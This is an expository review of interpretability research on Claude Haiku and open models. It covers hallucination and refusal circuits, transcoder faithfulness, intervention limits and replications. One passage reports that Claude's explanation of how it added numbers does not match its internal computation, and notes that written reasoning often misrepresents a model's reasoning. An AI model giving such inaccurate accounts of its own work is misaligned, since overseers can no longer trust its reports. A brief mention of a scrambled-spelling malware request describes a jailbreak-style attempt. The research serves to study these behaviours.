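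Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku's recognition of Karpathy's name suppresses its default of declining to answer, even though the model lacks the answer. Once the model starts an answer, the most plausible guess is a famous paper from the right field. Suppressing the recognition features stopped the false answer, which supports this explanation, but the evidence comes from one question about one person.

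Lack of knowledge may also be too simple an explanation for Haiku's error. In one longer answer printed with these tests, Haiku names AlexNet, then writes that others were the paper's main authors and gives "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. Haiku therefore had a correct title available, at least after writing the wrong one, so the error may lie partly in how it chose among the papers it associated with him.

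### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

Haiku knows both Jordan's name and his sport, and it knows neither for Batkin, so these two cases can't show whether the circuit checks the name or the answer. In the Karpathy case, Haiku knows the name but not the answer, and it behaves as if it had checked the name.

This makes "known answer" a slightly generous label, because a check for a known answer would depend on the question as well as the person. Haiku presumably knows what field Karpathy works in, so the check should pass a question about his field but not one about a paper Haiku can't recall. Recognizing the person is a useful substitute because a model trained on a lot of text about someone can usually answer common questions about them, but this substitute fails on less common questions about familiar people.

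Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the error as happening when Haiku recognises a name "but doesn't know anything else about that person". The Karpathy example doesn't fit, since Haiku clearly knew his field. Partial knowledge is in some ways a harder problem, because it makes a false answer more plausible.

Researchers could test whether the "known answer" features track a familiar name or knowledge of the answer by asking Haiku many questions about one famous person, from easy to obscure. If the features were as active for Michael Jordan's sport as for the name of his primary school, they would be tracking the name. If their activity fell as Haiku's accuracy fell, they would contain some information about the answer. Lindsey and colleagues do not report such a test.

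### Known and unknown entities in open models

The Haiku study built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 recognized an entity. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked a model to complete facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

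They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of the two kinds of name. For feature $j$, with $f_j$ standing for the fraction of names on which it is active, the separation score is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only on known entities, and a score near −1 means it is active almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types were in the middle layers. One Gemma feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". Features for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

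The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream. Adding the vector for unknown entities made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. The model declined much less often when the researchers edited its weights so that no layer could write in that vector's direction. Adding the vector for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

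The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was fine-tuned for chat, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues think this suggests that fine-tuning reuses an existing recognition mechanism. That would also fit the two Batkin prompts, where Haiku declines only in the conversation format, but nobody has compared Haiku before and after fine-tuning.

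Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown entities separately, by how well each one distinguished the two groups. The Haiku graphs add the connections between such features. They suggest that the "unknown name" features are active by default, that the "known answer" features suppress them, and that both affect a third group of features that produces the apology. The graphs also link this mechanism to a naturally occurring error.

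The Gemma study also covers attention, which the Haiku graphs leave out. Models recall a fact about a person partly through attention heads that read from the name and carry the fact to the end of the prompt. In Gemma, some of these heads attended more to known names than unknown ones. Steering with the feature for unknown entities reduced the heads' attention to the name, even when the name was familiar. Recognition may therefore affect whether the model looks up the fact, as well as whether it declines to answer.

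The Gemma results are limited evidence about the Karpathy example because the sorting rule excludes entities that a model knows only some things about. With these entities, a model can recognize the name but not know the answer to a question.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the published Gemma features. The features still separated known from unknown entities on new examples, and strong steering still worked. Gemma declined 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities without steering, and 79% when steered with the feature for unknown entities.

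That steering adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, so Che and Li tested whether the feature has the same effect at values it reaches naturally. On another 400 questions, they set the feature at the name's last token to near the 95th percentile of its normal range. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting the feature to the value it reaches under the published steering raised refusals by 12 points.

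They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the feature's value between them. Gemma declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often. If the feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown question should have made Gemma decline the known one about as often as the unknown one. Copying it transferred 12% of the difference, and copying the value of the feature for known entities transferred 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

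In another test, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The alias questions are the reverse of the Karpathy case, because the model may know the answer but fail to connect it to the name.

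These results suggest that Gemma's recognition of a name is spread over more of its activity than one feature captures. Che and Li found larger effects when they used the average difference between known and unknown names as a direction, but the effects varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the direction to its value for unknown names reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, while removing the direction eliminated only 7%. The direction is nearly enough to make Llama decline, but Llama still declines without it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, setting the direction to its value for unknown names reproduced 27% of the difference, and removing it eliminated 61%.

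The same question applies to Haiku, where the interventions used strengths of five to twenty. Haiku's supernodes each contain several features, and its "known answer" features respond to whole questions as well as names, so these features may account for more of the effect than the single Gemma features do. A test like the one on Gemma would set the "known answer" features on the Batkin question to exactly their values on the Jordan question. If Haiku then named a sport, the evidence for the circuit would be much stronger.

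### Is declining the default in other models?

Haiku learned to decline by default in training, and other models, which may have been trained differently, decline at very different rates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 62.9% of the factual questions in a test set called PopQA, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognise names, found that some models often answered "unknown" when asked about obscure names, while others always wrote a confident biography. The models that always wrote a biography either lack a default like Haiku's or have one that almost anything can override.

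Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models from five families. For each question $x$, they measured the model's preference just before its first word. They took the highest score of any token that would start an answer, $z_{c^*}$, and subtracted the highest score of any token that would start a phrase like "I don't know", $z_{a^*}$:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

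A positive $\Delta$ means that the model is about to answer, and in 97.6% of cases the sign matched what the models went on to write. On average, $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which included some about unknowable things and others whose supporting text lacked the answer.

The researchers then found the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for this preference, about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining tended to act later, as a correction that was often too weak. When the researchers strongly amplified the components that promoted answering, the models almost never declined questions they could have answered. Amplifying the components that promoted declining, even a thousandfold, didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

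This is almost the reverse of the Haiku account, in which the model declines by default unless recognition overrides it. The models may work differently, or the difference could come from the questions, since Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested missing information rather than unfamiliar names. They also studied whole heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than features. A single head or MLP can contain some features that favour answering and others that favour declining, so a default like Haiku's could be hard to see. Running their method on the Batkin and Jordan questions in the same ten models would show whether the type of question matters.

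### Using recognition to reduce hallucination

If models carry information about whether they know something, training can teach them to act on it. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to reproduce the effects of steering that separates known from unknown questions, so the model doesn't need steering when it runs. On questions about entities that the training had not included, the hallucination rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed above 95%. The transfer to new questions suggests that the model learned something general about its own knowledge, but it doesn't show that the training used a circuit like Haiku's.

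Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the contributions of the components they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own preference. With it, the model declined 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32%. The components' contributions evidently contain information that the model loses when it adds them together.

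Adjusting individual features has worked less well. Che and Li cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering one feature did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and switching off several features increased hallucination. They also cite work that found separate directions for detecting invented entities and for controlling refusal, so a model may detect an unfamiliar name without declining to answer.

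### Errors that recognition doesn't explain

The Haiku circuit explains why a model might start to answer a question about a familiar name when it should have declined, but not which false answer it then gives. Haiku also invented a value for the cosine of 23423, a question with no person or place to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues' questions about unknowable events raise a similar problem, because a model can recognise every word in them and still have no way to know the answer.

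Other errors come from false or outdated information in the training data, as Ferrando and colleagues mention. A model that learned the wrong date for a famous battle would recognise the battle and have an answer ready, so even a perfect check on whether it had an answer would not prevent the error.

A model can also lose access to facts it once knew. *MoRFI* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on facts they didn't already know. The more unknown facts the training contained, the worse the models became at recalling what they had known before. Steering single features restored some of that knowledge. Between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts were ones that a comparison model, fine-tuned only on familiar facts, could still recall. The information was therefore still in the model, and recognition might have worked normally while recall failed.

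For errors of this kind, signs that a particular answer is wrong may be more useful than signs that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such signs by comparing the questions a chat model got right with those it got wrong, excluding any it declined. They found a feature that is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. If one answer were right and another wrong, the feature's activity just before each reply would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time.

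*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found something similar with probes that predicted whether Llama would either refuse a question or answer it wrongly. On PopQA, the probes beat predictions based only on the question's text by 24.9 points. The advantage was still 20.8 points when refused questions were left out, so the probes were mostly detecting whether answers were right or wrong, not whether Llama would refuse. Llama gave some wrong answers even though its internal activity contained evidence that they were wrong.

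## How far can the graphs be trusted?

The circuits for rhymes, sums, antonyms and refusals all come from prompts on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. They present the published cases as existence proofs, each giving evidence of a mechanism in Haiku on particular prompts. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it, and they call their selection biased because it depends on what their tools can detect.

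One couplet is enough to show that Haiku can hold a rhyme word on a line break. Showing that it usually does so would take a fair sample of poems, but the researchers chose prompts because their graphs made sense. Transcoders may also handle short chains of clear concepts better than diffuse computations. If so, the successful graphs would show short chains of clear concepts even if Haiku worked differently on other prompts. This selection affects the follow-up experiments less, because the researchers tried to run them only after choosing the cases, so a convincing graph could still fail its test.

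### How close is the replacement?

Most measurements of the method's accuracy come from the 18-layer research model, where the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Haiku's transcoder fits less closely by at least one measure. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder and 11.5% for the largest 18-layer one, even though Haiku's used an average of 235 features per token compared with 88.

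Researchers can also score the graph for a single prompt by how much of the output it traces back to the words of the prompt. They take the absolute weight of every edge and rescale the weights so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of weights, the influence of each node on every other node, through paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

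The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If the output gets half its input from an error node and half from a feature, and that feature gets half its input from another error node and half from a token, the score is 0.25. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit when the graph explains most of the inputs to the important nodes, even if those inputs can't be traced all the way back to the prompt.

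The 18-layer model's graph for a prompt ending in "telephone" had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With single-layer transcoders, the graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning lowers these scores. In the graph for an acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

The diagrams in the case studies show only part of a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. So there is no measure of how much of Haiku's answer the Austin or rabbit diagram accounts for.

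These scores describe the replacement model, and Haiku could still reach the same answer by other steps. To test for this, the researchers made the same small change inside the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The match got worse with every further layer, more so for size than for direction. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity more accurately, but their match was slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

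The graphs did better in a test on 20 prompts, in which the researchers switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The graph's estimates of influence ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Graphs therefore seem reasonably reliable for identifying which features affect which others, but they poorly predict how large an effect will be many layers later. The Haiku case studies mostly rely on identifying which features affect which others.

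### Where the graph has no edge

The graphs take Haiku's attention patterns as given, and on some prompts the answer depends entirely on where Haiku attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". Research on much simpler models had already explained how those models do this. Their attention heads find an earlier place where the current word, "Aunt", appeared, and copy the word that followed it. The graph shows none of this, so the researchers call the result a kind of regression from that earlier work.

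The researchers found the same gap on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. They then found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter.

In the antonym study, the graph is missing an edge in the middle of the circuit, between the antonym features and the features that promote "large". Lindsey and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line and describe it as a kind of counterexample to their method. The evidence that Haiku applies an antonym operation to "small" therefore comes mainly from the swaps, in which replacing the antonym features with synonym features made the model produce synonyms in all three languages. The swaps don't show what the attention heads read from "small",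 or how that leads to "large".

Error nodes also interrupt the paths through a graph, especially on unusual text. When a user sent Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers found refusal features at the end of the prompt but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Attribution graphs give much better evidence that a step exists than that it doesn't, because a step missing from the graph could be inside an error node. A step that appears in the graph and passes its tests can be well supported even if the graph has many error nodes. There is therefore stronger evidence that Haiku divides when it reasons backward than that it guesses a cosine without calculating or adds 36+59 without carrying.

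### Features that matter by staying silent

A graph includes only features that are active on the prompt. This keeps it small enough to read, since nearly all of the 30 million features are off, but an inactive feature can also help explain an answer. Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball partly because its "can't answer" features are weak or off. Any that are fully off would not appear in a graph traced back from "Basketball".

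The researchers found this part of the circuit by comparing two prompts. They looked for features that were active on the Batkin question or the Jordan question, then traced what suppressed the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question. Ameisen and colleagues expect such contrasting pairs to be essential for many circuits, but someone has to think of the right pair first. Attribution graphs were meant to find mechanisms without researchers having to guess them, so this requirement partly removes their advantage. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive features become active, which would not require guessing a second prompt.

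The same limitation may affect the Karpathy example. The graph can show what suppressed the apology because the researchers already knew about the apology features. Other features might normally stop Haiku from naming a paper Karpathy didn't write. If they were inactive on that question, neither the graph nor the Jordan comparison would reveal them.

### Split features and groups made by hand

Transcoders often divide a concept more finely than researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features from larger transcoders tended to be less general. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some inputs, so that a feature for American cities might be active on all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

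The transcoder may split a concept that Haiku represents once into separate features for different languages, such as a European feature and a Chinese one for smallness. The counts of features shared between English, French and Chinese would then understate how much Haiku shares across them, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

To work around feature splitting, the researchers group related features into supernodes. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts do the same job in an acronym, so the researchers treat them as one. Some features fit poorly in their group. The "Michael Jordan" group in one of the 18-layer model's graphs contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

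The rhyme study has a more misleading example. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the last layers that is active just before the word "rabbit" but lowers the score of "rabbit" and raises the scores of "ra" and "bit". They suspect that features like this adjust how confident the model is. Anyone who labelled it only from the texts where it is active would group it with the "say rabbit" features, which raise the score of "rabbit". The researchers' rule that features in a group should have effects of the same sign would catch this mistake, but not features that push in the same direction for different reasons.

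Ameisen and colleagues expect many such cases outside arithmetic. Labels like "unknown entity" probably cover features that do different jobs at different depths in the model. That might be one reason raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question didn't make Haiku decline, but nobody has split the group to check.

### What an intervention can prove

Since the replacement model can differ from Haiku, the case for each circuit depends on interventions in Haiku itself. These interventions are less independent of the graph than they appear because they use constrained patching, which sets every MLP's output up to a chosen layer and lets the model compute normally only after that layer.

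Suppose a graph contains the chain Dallas, Texas, "say Austin", and the researchers suppress the Dallas features. They calculated the edge from Dallas to Texas by multiplying what the Dallas features write by what the Texas features read. If the Texas features are at or before the chosen layer, the experiment repeats that multiplication, so their activity must fall by the predicted amount unless there is an error in the code. The later steps do test the graph, because Haiku might have other mechanisms that outweigh the predicted effect, or the link from Texas to "say Austin" might exist only in the replacement model.

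The researchers also choose the layer, typically by trying several and using the one with the largest effect. They change whole groups of features and check mainly whether the others go up or down, so the experiments test far less detail than the graph predicts. This helps explain why the interventions in the case studies mostly succeeded even though the layer-by-layer comparison of the two models was so discouraging.

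Changes in Haiku's actual answers are stronger evidence, because the patching doesn't guarantee them. An answer can disappear because the researchers removed a necessary step or because they damaged the model, but damage can't plausibly explain a specific new answer, such as "Sacramento" in the Texas-California swap.

Strong steering makes the test results harder to interpret. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so even the mildest setting in the addition tests, minus one times the usual activity, puts Haiku in a state it never reaches by itself. The rhyme and refusal tests used much stronger steering. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph but are only part of the mechanism, so researchers have to steer them more strongly to make up for the rest.

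A strong enough intervention may also send the model down a route it doesn't normally use. Che and Li found that a feature in Gemma that controlled refusals under strong steering had almost no effect at its natural values. A weak intervention, on the other hand, can fail even though the features matter, because neural networks often have backup pathways that take over when researchers disable one component. A strong intervention that succeeds is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but finding out whether they normally do requires a test at natural values, like Che and Li's.

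### A transcoder that skips a step

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute its outputs differently from the model it imitates. They call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates it in a model small enough that its true circuit is known.

The model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The researchers set its weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

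$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

When both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. When only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and $i$ is 0. The answer therefore takes two steps, and the model cannot produce it without the second-layer neuron.

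The researchers trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the model's activity perfectly. The single-layer transcoder learned a feature in the second layer that reads the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does. When pushed hard enough to use few features, the cross-layer transcoder used only eight, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated when one of the pairs was equal.

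A graph built from this transcoder would give the right answer every time but misrepresent the model's method, because its edges would run straight from the inputs to the answer, as if the model had memorised a table.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. It depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoders. A feature that writes to $N$ layers, with decoders of equal length $d$, has a combined length of

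$$\lVert W_{dec} \rVert = \sqrt{N d^2} = \sqrt{N}\,d$$

When a feature writes to two layers, the combined length of its decoders is about 1.4 times that of a single decoder, whereas two separate features would incur the penalty twice. The penalty also levels off for features that are clearly active, so the extra decoder adds even less to it. Training therefore does little to encourage a representation of the intermediate step when an early feature can produce the later result directly.

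### Does this happen in real models?

In larger models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the researchers looked for signs of the same bias. They trained cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on the small GPT-2 model. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer transcoders' active features were spread fairly evenly. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the most likely next word. The contributions grew steadily through the model with single-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

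They also compared the two kinds of graph on a memorised text, the MIT software licence, at the point where Gemma continues "sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for forms of "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph, which mostly runs from features for individual words to the output. The single-layer graph suggests that Gemma uses its general grammar and adds a little memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests memorisation alone.

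This evidence is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges. Gemma may look up the licence word by word, in which case the cross-layer graph is right. The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, so a complete lookup table is tiny, while a language model can't store a table of everything it might read. The experiments also leave out attention.

If the bias affects Haiku's transcoder, the transcoder should omit intermediate steps more often than it invents them. That would make the steps the researchers found, such as Texas or the "_6 + _9" feature, somewhat more credible and the shortcuts less credible. For example, part of the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" could be a route through Texas that the transcoder has merged into a single step.

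Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a mild form of this. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but only the longer one shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

The toy model paper suggests two changes to training. The penalty could apply to each decoder separately, which would remove the smaller penalty on features that write to many layers, or each feature could write only to the next few layers. For existing graphs, the simplest precaution is to build a second graph from single-layer transcoders and treat any disagreement between the two as a reason for further tests.

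### Would a random network produce explanations too?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has problems similar to those of a 2009 brain-imaging study. Several interpretability methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

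In the paper's own example, probes on the activity of a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, could still classify film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. The paper also cites findings of apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random transformers. It also cites Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched toy networks for circuits and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks.

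The proposed control is to rerun the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and to count only what goes beyond the result there. Partly trained versions of the model could serve as further controls. The paper applies such a test to probes, and some findings disappear while many of the others shrink, but it doesn't apply the test to attribution graphs.

For Haiku, a control using a randomised copy of the model would be most useful for testing feature labels. Researchers could train a transcoder on the copy, then ask people to label features from both models without knowing which model each came from. Features that respond to a single word would probably appear in both, since even a random network represents different words as different lists of numbers. Features for antonyms or unfamiliar names would be more surprising in the random copy. If people labelled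 those just as confidently there, the labels in the case studies would lose much of their value.

Steering random groups of features just as hard as the chosen ones would show how often Haiku breaks down regardless of which features the researchers change. This control would help with vaguer results, such as Haiku answering "Hypothetical" to the Jordan question when the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features. It matters less for the swaps, because a random change is very unlikely to produce the capital of the right state.

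A trained network may contain several pathways that could each produce the answer alone, so several different explanations can all pass their tests. The paper calls this problem overdetermination, and random controls don't solve it. Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin are a small example. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for such cases and calls the comparison with random networks a low bar.

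### Repeating the method on open models

Outside researchers can now use the method on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released *circuit-tracer* (2025), an open library that builds and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to test them. Ready-made transcoders exist for models including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 models up to 14B and Gemma 3 models up to 27B. Most of those for the larger models are single-layer. Training cross-layer ones takes a lot of computing, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 210 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a 2B model and more than 3,800 hours for a 9B model.

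Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed the early results together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of its original findings, usually on simpler behaviours because the models were small. When Gemma 2 2B is given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", but it also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The library first supported only single-layer transcoders, so if this graph used them, the similar shortcut in Haiku is less likely to result from cross-layer training.

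Some of the new graphs are harder to interpret. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Several features favoured larger numbers, as expected, but another promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". The reviewers can't tell whether the models really combine these features or the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into several.

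Open tools help most with selection bias, because they let people outside Anthropic choose the prompts. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Measuring the success rate would still require drawing prompts at random and counting the graphs that explain nothing.

The joint review adds further limitations. Transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. If a model places numbers on a helix and adds them by combining angles, a transcoder may split the smooth curve into many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The lookup features for 36+59 could therefore be fragments of a more regular method in Haiku. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in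 general. The operand plots, which cover 10,000 sums, partly make up for this in arithmetic, but the antonym and rhyme studies have no check as thorough.

A replacement model that imitates the original more closely doesn't necessarily give better graphs. The reviewers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the average replacement score, which measures how much of each answer the graphs trace back to the prompt, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

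### Tracing attention

The joint review also mentions later work that extends attribution graphs to attention, which its authors had not yet seen reproduced on open models. Ameisen and colleagues had described how this could work in principle. An attention head decides how strongly to read from one position while working at another by comparing the model's states at the two positions. If each state is a sum of features, the comparison splits into pairs:

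$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, (d_i^T W d_j)$$

Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that attends, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at a position it might attend to. $W$ is that head's fixed weight matrix. In the antonym study, $i$ could be an antonym feature on the last token and $j$ a size feature on the word "small". A large value for that pair would be direct evidence for the link the published diagram shows as a dotted line.

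The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With about 235 active features at each position, there could be some 55,000 pairs to consider for each head and every two positions. Several heads may also share one job, so that none can be understood alone. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training a replacement for the attention layers, as the transcoder replaces the MLPs. This would add another approximation with its own errors, and would not fix the split features and skipped steps in the existing transcoder.

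Methods for explaining attention can be tested on open models. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui used experiments without a transcoder to identify five attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. A method that explains attention correctly should find the same five heads without using their results.

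## Which findings surprised the authors, and which did they expect?

Lindsey and colleagues present attribution graphs as a way to find mechanisms that nobody has thought of. They compare the method to a microscope. They want to look at a model with as few assumptions as possible and "potentially be surprised by what we see", instead of testing ideas they already had. Surprise is therefore part of their argument for the method, since less laborious methods might have been enough to confirm what researchers already believed about rhymes, sums, languages and refusals.

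The best evidence of what the team expected comes from its paper and its announcement for general readers, which it published on the same day, after it knew the results.

### What the team wrote

In the announcement, Anthropic writes that the researchers "were often surprised". It gives three examples from the ten behaviours they studied: how the model rhymes, its default of declining to answer, and its response to a jailbreak.

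Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise its rhyme and instead found evidence of planning, but they describe their expectation in slightly different ways. In the paper, they "initially hypothesized" that they would find improvisation. In the announcement, they call this "our guess" in one place and say in another that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". The last phrase implies a study built around the expectation, which is stronger than a guess. If they were trying to demonstrate improvisation, they had little reason to look for early "rabbit" features, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain why they found them. This point is weaker if they only had a hunch.

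Anthropic calls it "counter-intuitive" that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim to have discovered the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar names. They say they corroborate Ferrando and colleagues' findings and add the circuit behind them. They also weren't very surprised that Haiku named the AlexNet paper when asked for one by Karpathy, but they wanted to know why it had answered at all.

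In the same case study, the authors predicted from the graph that raising the "unknown name" features would make Haiku decline the Michael Jordan question. It did not, and they list this unwelcome surprise among their "unexpected results". It is better documented than their surprise about the rhyme, because readers can compare the graph with the outcome.

The team presents the multilingual result as support for a known idea, and the announcement calls it "additional evidence". Lindsey and colleagues begin that case study by citing earlier work on features that several languages share, and say researchers did not understand how such features fit together into circuits. They also say published work conflicts on whether models think in English, so almost any answer would have agreed with some earlier research.

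Neither text says that the addition result surprised anyone. The announcement raises two possibilities, a memorised table and the school method, then says that Claude instead uses parallel paths. This is a natural way to explain the result to general readers, but it doesn't show that the researchers had believed either possibility. They already knew the "bag of heuristics" account, since the operand plots came from the same work. In the list of main findings at the start of the paper, Lindsey and colleagues' entry for addition describes the same circuitry working in very different contexts and doesn't mention the two paths.

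Claude's mismatched explanation of its arithmetic is harder to classify as expected or surprising. The researchers write that they were curious whether Claude could describe its own heuristics, so they asked. They comment on its reply with "Apparently not!", and the announcement introduces the result with "Strikingly". This wording suggests they found the result memorable, but their curiosity doesn't show that they expected a particular answer. In the paper's case study on medical diagnosis, they write that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal reasoning, and cite earlier evidence, so another example probably didn't shock them.

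| Finding | The team's words | Earlier hypothesis or evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes planned ahead | "we had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" | Improvisation; some evidence of look-ahead, mostly in games | Surprise |
| Parallel paths in addition | "a bit different than standard algorithms for addition used by humans" | Many simple heuristics; rough size and remainders computed in parallel | Largely anticipated, with new detail |
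| Explanation that doesn't match the sum | "Apparently not!" and "Strikingly" | Written reasoning often misrepresents the computation | Striking to them, but in line with earlier work |
| Features shared between languages | "additional evidence for a kind of conceptual universality" | Shared concepts, possibly closest to English | Expected |
| Declining by default | "counter-intuitive" for the default, "corroborate" for the entity features | Separate features for known and unknown entities | Surprise about the default only |

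The verdicts on addition and the explanation are inferences from the wording, because the team never says what it expected there.

### What journalists added

In his Time article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo describes the rhyme experiment much as Anthropic does, but adds that the scientists "didn't have high expectations" when they gave the model the couplet. That phrase is his. In its own texts, the team describes only the kind of circuit it expected.

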